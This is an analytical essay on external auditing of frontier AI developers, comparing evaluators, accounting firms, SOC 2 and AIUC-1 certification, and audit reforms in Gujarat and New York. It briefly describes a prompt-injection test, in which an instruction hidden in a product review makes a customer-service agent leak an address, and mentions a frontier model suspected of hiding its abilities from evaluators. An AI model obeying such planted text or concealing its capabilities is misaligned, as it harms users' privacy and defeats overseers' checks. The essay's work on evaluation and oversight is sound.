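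Applied strictly, however, the rule is too demanding. Financial auditors examine banks without having an expert in every kind of trading. They check the controls around the traders' work and call in specialists for the hardest valuations. Checking work can also take less skill than doing it, since someone who couldn't have designed a filter can still count how often it fails.

A more workable rule would require a counterpart for each role in which an undetected mistake could cause severe harm. These roles would probably include initial training, later training, safeguards, security and release decisions, but not marketing or payroll. One experienced auditor might cover two of them, but a team would still need several specialisms before it could start. Chiodo's rule therefore supports Brundage's case for mixed teams but also makes each team more expensive.

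### Who could do the work

The table gives rough judgements about typical organisations of each kind. Individual organisations will differ.

| Provider | Technical skill | Audit discipline | Independence | Capacity | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | High | Improving, but rooted in research | METR takes no fees; close social ties to developers | Very small | Adequate so far |
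| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | High | Moderate | Strong towards developers; exposed to politics | Small; pay limits hiring | Strong; staff can hold security clearances |
| Accounting firms | Weak on frontier models | Strong | Clients usually choose and pay; many firms also sell advice | Large | Strong for business records; little experience with model weights |
| Testing and certification bodies, such as UL Solutions | Strong on products, weaker on models | Strong | Clients pay, but accreditors can inspect the work | Moderate to large | Strong for product designs |
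| Security-testing firms | Strong on security, weaker on model behaviour | Moderate to strong | Clients pay, but income comes from many of them | Moderate | Strong |
| Universities | High in narrow fields | Weak | Varies with research funding and career plans | Large pool, mostly part-time | Weak |
| Start-ups | Varies | Mostly unproven | Weak while a few clients provide most of the income | Small, but can grow quickly | Unproven |

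Non-profit evaluators know the models best, but they began as researchers, and METR once refused to be called an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", done under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. METR has since obtained much better access.

Social ties between auditors and developers remain a concern. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, a fact METR itself discloses. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. That may be right, but applying those rules throughout such a small field would exclude many of the people who understand the models. A mixed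 team is a compromise in which METR's experts do the technical work and someone without friends at the developer writes the conclusions.

Small organisations are also attractive targets for thieves who want a developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. Mixed teams add to the risk because a team drawn from four organisations, for example, has four networks to defend.

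Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to answer them well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods neglect this need and suggests using cryptography and special hardware to address it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already piloted secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an evaluation can run.

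Accounting, certification and security firms bring tested procedures and many more staff, but their existing AI services mostly don't address the dangers of frontier models. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is preparing to accredit firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate would show that a developer has orderly procedures, but its model could still help someone make biological weapons. The security-assessment firm Schellman also sells accredited AI assurance, as its chief executive discloses in an article criticising the White House's plans for AI auditing (Desai's *Schellman CEO*, 2026).

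Large firms also have an advantage in independence because they have other clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. If there were six frontier developers and a specialist firm audited all of them for equal fees, with no other clients, each would provide nearly 17 per cent of its fees, which is above either threshold.

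### The argument for state auditors

Government institutes seem best suited to audits that involve the most sensitive secrets. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) by comparing nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They looked at who develops the audit methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

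Public bodies tended to do more of this work when the possible harm to outsiders was great, the risk was poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". In aviation, the state is heavily involved at every stage. Radio devices pose less danger and are produced in huge numbers, so private auditors test them and the state supervises the auditors.

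If this approach were applied to AI, the state, or specialists it appoints, would run the tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and most security arrangements, and run tests that need only ordinary queries. This division makes sense because the most serious tests produce dangerous evidence. For example, a list of questions that defeat a model's biological safeguards could help an attacker. State auditors can hold security clearances, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

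Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing but did not assess its quality. Aviation is one of their leading examples of state involvement, yet the regulator left most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. A regulator without enough expert staff may end up relying on the company even if the law intends otherwise.

Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff. They took the number of public staff in other regimes and adjusted it for the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these figures rough, and industry size is a doubtful guide because the estimates would double if the same few developers doubled their revenue.

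If METR can't fill posts at half a million dollars, an institute on government pay scales would struggle to hire even the lowest of these numbers. Secrecy and independence are therefore much stronger arguments for government audits than capacity is. Irwin reports that Sara Jacobs, a member of the US House of Representatives, nevertheless wants the government to do some of the checking while private auditors build capacity. This temporary arrangement would have to recruit from the same small pool of qualified people.

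### How many auditors would six developers need?

This calculation is illustrative, and several inputs are guesses. According to Stan, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. METR's autumn review of Anthropic covered a single question and took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If a full AAL-2 audit covered five questions of that size (misuse, unintended behaviour, security, harm to users, and governance), it would take 140 person-weeks, and auditing all six companies every year would take 840 person-weeks annually.

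Suppose also that a specialist works 44 weeks a year, spending half of them on audits and the other half building tests and keeping up with research. The six audits would then need about 38 specialists (840 ÷ 22). If 50 qualified people were available outside the developers, there would be enough.

The assumed audit length is at least consistent with Brundage and colleagues' price for AAL-2, since 140 weeks of work at AVERI's average cost per employee would come to about $1.5 million.

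Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Person-weeks a year | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 38 |
| One question per audit instead of five | 168 | 8 |
| Twelve auditors on each question for eleven weeks | 3,960 | 180 |
| Three extra risk evaluations per developer, at 28 person-weeks each | 1,344 | 61 |
| Twelve developers instead of six | 1,680 | 76 |
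| 33 weeks a year on audits instead of 22 | 840 | 25 |
| 11 weeks a year on audits instead of 22 | 840 | 76 |

The team size of twelve comes from Stein and colleagues, who guessed that collecting the evidence on one threat might take up to a dozen auditors. The extra evaluations are based on a Massachusetts bill that would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months, in addition to an annual audit.

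The depth of the audits has by far the largest effect on how many specialists are needed. Doubling the number of developers doubles the need, but moving from narrow audits to very thorough ones increases it more than twentyfold. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends on how thorough people agree an audit must be. The six companies could all keep their promise with eight specialists if they bought narrow audits.

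The result also depends on the assumed supply of 50 people; 25 would be too few for even the basic version. The calculation treats specialists as interchangeable, but 50 experts in model behaviour could not properly audit a company's security. It also doesn't account for permanent placements. Extending METR's arrangement at Anthropic to all six developers would take 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August.

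### Training, secondment, accreditation and automation

The UK government's 2025 roadmap considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying processes could freeze methods that are still changing, and a comparable scheme in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average. Accrediting firms requires technical standards, and few exist yet.

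The order seems sensible, but people need training before they can be certified. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. The government therefore planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and specify the skills the work requires. By June 2026 the consortium had divided up its tasks, with the computing institute BCS leading on professional standards and the trade association techUK representing industry, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of checking highly capable AI, only slightly more than AVERI wanted for 14 people over two years.

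Recruiting from universities is probably the fastest way to find more auditors with technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have those skills and could use the income. Teaching a machine-learning researcher how to sample records and document evidence should take much less time than teaching an accountant machine learning. But many graduate students hope to work for a frontier developer and may not want to antagonize one.

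Secondment, or lending staff from one organisation to another, could spread skills without waiting for new graduates. A non-profit evaluator could lend an engineer to an accounting firm for six months and take one of its auditors in return. Lending developers' staff to auditors is harder. Someone who has just come from Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in auditing Anthropic, and OpenAI would hesitate to show its secrets to someone who has just come from a competitor. A cooling-off period addresses the conflict but keeps a scarce specialist idle. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, as long as they did not lead the audit. This exception would be reasonable while specialists are so scarce, provided the audit report disclosed it.

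Accreditation helps customers and regulators recognise good auditors, but it doesn't create more of them. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI, audit methods and ethics, with extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without the certificate could still do technical work under supervision, which matters because a strict entry requirement would shrink the supply of auditors just as demand arrives. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them. Combining the two would help small evaluators that can't afford to wait for clients, and would make them less financially dependent on developers.

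Qualified auditors may also refuse the work for fear of being sued. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could bring a lawsuit that ruins a small firm, and the riskiest developers are the most likely to receive such reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The limits matter because protecting both the auditor and the developer could leave the victims of an accident with nobody to sue.

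Automation could help sooner than any of these measures. Software can rerun a developer's tests, search training logs for unexplained gaps and compare thousands of decisions with the written policy. It is less suited to deciding what to investigate or noticing that an employee seems afraid to answer. If 60 per cent of the work in the illustrative audit were suitable for automation, and automation cut the time for that part by 90 per cent, the audit would shrink from 140 person-weeks to about 64, and the six developers would need about 18 specialists instead of 38. Even if automation cut the time for that part to zero, 56 person-weeks of work would remain for people.

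The auditor also has to choose which AI to use. A model made by the developer under audit might judge that developer or its other models too leniently, and the auditor would struggle to rule this out. Using a competitor's model could mean sending the developer's secrets to the competitor's servers. Running an open model on the auditor's own machines would avoid both problems, if the model were good enough at the work and the auditor could keep the machines secure.

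## Accountants and certifiers: the joint offering of AICPA and AIUC

Accounting firms have far more trained staff than the specialist evaluators, and they have long-established rules about evidence and independence. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched a service for checking AI with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that helps to fund AVERI. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking.

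The service combines two existing checks, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. A SOC 2 examination looks at how a company runs its systems and protects its customers' data. Certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, looks at a particular agent. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* argues that buyers need both, because SOC 2 covers the supplier but not what the agent does when somebody gives it a malicious instruction. SOC 2 does leave that gap, although Fieldguide has an interest in saying so because it sells a certified agent.

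### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC 2 is an attestation, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion on a company's statement. Only licensed accounting firms may perform one, as Carbone notes in *AICPA and SOC 2*. Suppose a company sells an AI agent to online shops to answer customers' questions about their orders. The agent can look up names, addresses and purchases, so before signing a contract, a shop wants to know that this information is safe.

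The company's managers first describe their system and state in writing that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A control is a measure that prevents or catches a failure, such as requiring a manager to approve every employee's request to see customer records. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly). The criteria are mostly goals, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them, so two companies with equally clean reports may protect their data quite differently.

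The accountant then questions staff, inspects settings and checks a sample of records. If the company received 300 access requests in six months, the accountant might pick 25 at random and check that a manager approved each one. If 30 of the 300 lacked approval, the sample would have only a 6 per cent chance of missing them all. If three lacked approval, that chance would be 77 per cent. Sampling can therefore detect common lapses but often misses rare ones. That may be tolerable when a lapse exposes a few addresses, but is much less so when a lapse could let a thief copy a frontier model's weights.

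In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant judges whether they worked over three to twelve months, according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. The shop should prefer Type 2, because almost any company can appear well run on a single day.

The accountant's work has four possible outcomes. An unqualified opinion means that the managers' statement is fair in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means that it is fair apart from specified problems. An adverse opinion means that the problems are so serious and widespread that the statement as a whole is not fair. An accountant who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The report is private, and there is no badge or public register.

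### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC-1 covers six areas of risk: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society (Schellman, *What is AIUC-1?*, 2026). Reliability includes invented answers and unauthorised actions, and accountability includes who approves changes and what the company does after a failure.

An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff gather the company's policies and technical documents, look for gaps and help close them. They then run adversarial tests on the agent, and an outside auditor checks the evidence against the standard. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate, according to the *Response to Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international financial watchdog, in July 2026.

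AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly testing improves on SOC 2, which always describes the past, but an agent's behaviour can still change suddenly if its maker switches the underlying model. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after any such switch.

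Hundreds of tests can still miss a serious fault. KPMG (2026) put its agent platform aIQ Capture through more than 900 tests, which revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. Even if 900 tests had all been independent attempts to trigger the same serious fault, a clean result would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a fault that appears once in 300 attempts. The tests covered several kinds of fault, including invented answers and harmful content, so they give weaker evidence about any one kind.

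### Following a data leak through both checks

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leakage among the common risks of customer-service agents. Suppose someone asks the shop's agent for the address on another customer's order. In the SOC 2 examination, the accountant would check which employees can read the order database and whether managers approved their access. The accountant might also check whether the agent's own account can reach more records than it needs, but these checks would not establish whether the agent would give out the address.

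AIUC-1 has a compulsory control for this risk, A006. According to a copy of the control in myctrl.tools' *Prevent PII leakage*, the company should keep personal data out of the agent's answers and logs, and restrict staff access to it. The staff restriction largely repeats SOC 2's requirements, so the same evidence could probably serve for both. For the agent's answers, typical evidence is a screenshot of the code that filters out personal data, for example by recognising the pattern of a phone number or email address.

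A screenshot shows that the filter exists, but not that it works. For example, a pattern-matching filter might miss an answer that describes in words where the customer lives. The technical test is therefore the more valuable part. A tester could pose as the other customer or use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a product review. If the agent then reveals the address, the filter has failed.

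| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company under examination | The company, from auditors that AIUC has accredited |
| What the auditor sees | Records, settings and staff for the system that managers describe | Policies, settings and records for the chosen agent; AIUC runs the technical tests |
| Who receives the result | The company, which may show the report to customers | The company, which may advertise its certificate |
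| What follows a bad result | A qualified or adverse opinion, which may cost sales | More work to close the gaps before certification |

In both checks, the company decides what the auditor examines. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The certificate is much less informative for a customer who buys a different agent from the same company, or the certified agent connected to more tools.

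### Customers made SOC 2 common

SOC 2 spread mainly because business customers asked for it. AICPA links the need for such reports to outsourcing and the growing use of technology. A company that hands its payroll to a software supplier cannot watch the supplier's staff. If the supplier has 500 customers, each could send its own inspectors, but it is much cheaper for all of them to rely on one accountant's report. Once enough large customers expect such a report, a supplier without one loses sales.

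The same demand created a market for poor reports. Many clients want a SOC 2 report to satisfy a contract. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that a few accounting firms with few examiners may be signing large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says that some firms' reports are "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". If customers check only that a report exists, the supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

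Buyers of AI agents may be starting to behave like buyers of other software. Schellman says that businesses increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose suppliers, though Schellman profits if others believe this. Better evidence is that companies are paying for certification. Fieldguide announced its certificate in May 2026 (Bramwell, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026), followed by KPMG in August and the finance-software company BlackLine in November (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). CFO Dive also names the AI coding companies Lovable and Cursor. These purchases show that suppliers expect customers to care, but some may have bought certification early to stand out rather than because a customer insisted.

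None of these companies is among the six developers that have promised to hire outside auditors, and customer pressure on those six is likely to be weaker. A shop can choose among many suppliers of customer-service agents, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so their customers can't switch as easily. Customers also ask mostly about harms that would fall on them. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its records, but it has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Customer demand alone would therefore probably lead frontier developers to get thorough audits of data protection but very thin audits of catastrophic risk.

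### What the firms sell now

PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI on 3 June 2025, offering independent assurance and related services on whether companies design and run their AI systems responsibly. A month later, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA on the profession's role and cited PwC as an example.

Schellman was the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Its named clients include Fieldguide and the automation company UiPath. A second accounting firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation for the same work. Since May 2025 it has also been accredited to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. In July 2026 the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify against an international AI governance standard, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify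 Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* concedes that SOC reports were not designed to establish whether an AI system is accurate or biased. The firm therefore also sells "agreed-upon procedures", in which the client and the accountant agree on specific checks and the accountant reports the results without giving an overall opinion. This format could suit a narrow claim by a frontier developer. For example, an accountant could report the result after watching a specialist repeat the developer's test on biological weapons. Readers would still have to judge for themselves whether the checks were the right ones.

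### From customer-service agents to frontier developers

Accountants' rules would address some weaknesses in today's AI evaluations. When Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's review, METR could only disclose that this had happened. An accountant whose client seriously restricted an examination might have to qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, and customers understand what either outcome means. Accountants also review one another's work, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable system of inspection. The AICPA has issued guidance to help these peer reviewers find weaknesses in SOC 2 examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

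An audit needs definite criteria as well as a good procedure, and the joint offering's criteria are less useful to a frontier developer than its procedure. According to Aguardic, AIUC-1 includes a control on catastrophic misuse that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* reports that this control calls for a company to implement or document guardrails. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas.

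Documentation may be reasonable for the maker of a customer-service agent, because the agent relies largely on the safeguards in a model that somebody else trained. A frontier developer cannot rely on another company's safeguards, and its auditor would face the lack of detailed criteria that Brundage and colleagues described. Accountants cannot make up for missing criteria by following their own procedures more carefully.

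The partnership supplies some of the missing technical skill, since AIUC runs the tests. According to Schellman, AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic, and the research organisation MITRE helped to develop the standard. But testing an agent in use differs from examining the company that trained its model. AIUC tells banks that a test of the underlying model cannot show whether a particular agent is under proper control. Equally, an auditor who sees a refund agent behave well learns almost nothing about the model developer's unreleased models.

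The two jobs also call for different evidence. AIUC advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This works for refunds, where the harmful action leaves a record. An evaluator who suspects a frontier model of hiding its abilities has no such action to look up, and may have to read the model's reasoning as imperfect evidence, as METR did with GPT-5.

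### Advice, ownership and the profession's replies

Large accounting firms often sell advice as well as assurance. EY, for example, sells tailored AI systems, as Gaetano reports in *Tech news* (2026). A firm that helped a developer design its safeguards would be judging its own work if it later audited them. Even without that overlap, a firm hoping for a large consulting contract from the developer has a reason to be lenient. Schellman works only as an assessor and gives no advice. This removes the most obvious conflict, but Schellman still has a reason to please its clients, who may choose another assessor next year.

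AIUC combines more roles than an accounting firm could easily justify. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients close gaps, tests the result, issues the certificate and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses on certified agents themselves. The strength of that argument depends on what the insurance covers. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can spread the same false confidence to everyone. That warning applies to its own scheme, because AIUC does the testing for every certificate.

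Outside ownership of audit firms could also compromise their independence. The AICPA is considering how private equity and technology affect its independence rules, according to Cohn's *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (2026). Schellman has announced a strategic partnership with Goldman Sachs Alternatives, an investment business. If an audit firm's investors also held shares in a frontier developer, a harsh report could cost them money even if no auditor owned a share. An independence rule for frontier audits would therefore have to cover the firm's investors as well as its staff.

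Accountants argue that they have the credibility and skills to do the work. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* presents them as independent evaluators in a market where developers rarely let outsiders check their software. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* adds that many firms already assess the effects and risks of AI systems. This experience is good evidence that accountants can check how a business uses AI, but it does not show that they can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous.

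In the podcast *AIUC-1*, AIUC and Schellman respond to the charge that certificates will become as cheap and uniform as the worst SOC 2 reports. They say that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or fails them. A lazy auditor cannot fake this result as easily as a page of standard text. The argument is convincing for data leaks, which a tester can provoke and recognise, but less convincing for catastrophic risks, where the standard may accept a document instead of a test result.

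The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. Its October 2026 draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data poisoning, as Umesh reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them sooner. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, which suits a fast-moving technology better but gives outsiders less time to object. In December the AICPA and its partner body CIMA appointed Amy Pawlicki to coordinate their work on AI, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (2026).

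Accountants could do some useful work on frontier AI before there is a full standard on catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could state that, between January and June, its safety committee saw the complete results of the biological tests before every model release. An accountant could check that statement against release logs, test files and minutes. If there were only a handful of releases, the accountant could examine all of them instead of a sample. Without knowing any biology, the accountant could discover that the committee saw the results a week after a launch. Biologists and model testers would still have to judge whether the tests were good, which is the division of labour that Brundage proposes for mixed teams.

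## What earlier audit rules show about who chooses and pays: pollution in Gujarat and hiring software in New York

A company that needs a SOC 2 report chooses and pays the accountant who audits it, and can choose another the next year. Most audit markets work this way, so an auditor who reports problems may lose that client, and perhaps others who hear that the auditor is strict.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report would end the contract, writing one would cost the auditor $1 million. If outsiders would discover a softened report only 5 per cent of the time, honesty would be more profitable on average only if discovery cost the auditor more than $20 million ($1 million ÷ 0.05). Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one that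 isn't.

The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars as its consultant. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit listed American companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But companies still paid their auditors, and Congress did not adopt a proposal to make them change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the US financial regulator had backed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of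 no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, and reported their own test of such a reform in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of factories likely to cause heavy pollution. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

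The original rules contained several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and competition drove the price below the cost of a proper audit. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants in the study that stayed under the old rules paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

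The experiment covered all 473 plants in the relevant category around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of about $900 per plant, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.

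In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

If each plant had a separate one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have an 89 per cent chance of being re-checked on at least one.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old rules and found that auditors had been inventing many results. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Among the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. A result just under the limit lets the plant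 pass without arousing suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent, to five or six in every 100 readings, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the result cannot be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. This suggests that better rules can improve the work of existing auditors, which is encouraging for AI, where qualified auditors are too scarce to replace.

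About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per litre, so a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could improve by that much and still be far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

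Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear only for water pollution. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Without a regulator willing to do this, more accurate audits might have done little to reduce pollution.

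### Why the parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each change on its own, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks or the pay for accuracy.

The changes probably also depended on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the plant cannot choose but the fee is too low, the auditor may skip the measurements. If the fee is generous but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor may still take a bribe. Without random assignment, the risk of being caught in a re-check has to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being lenient.

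When the bonus for accuracy began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so something else could have changed at the same time. A government that copied only the central pool, without the bonus, could not count on an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

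### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City let audited companies choose and pay their own auditors, and relied on publicity instead. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to examine whether the tool favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity, and publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

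The main result is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

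The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, but only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot see how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

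Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the first months of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the required documents, as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of, for example, warehouse workers.

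The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of the employers, but the study cannot show how many of these broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a company that is breaking the rule from one that is exempt.

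Some employers may also have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for a required audit and then refused to publish it. Their lawyers may have advised against publishing because a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, whereas not publishing risked a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day.

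### What happened after the first year

The 2023 search came only a few months after the law took effect, but later evidence gives little support to the idea that some employers just needed more time. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but for 25 reports from 2023 they found only 13 successors from 2024. Nearly all of these came from the same auditor as before.

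The larger collection had worse results than the earlier one, with 53 per cent of the audits including at least one ratio below 0.8. But many of the audits were weak. One used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, so it couldn't show how the software treats real ones. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

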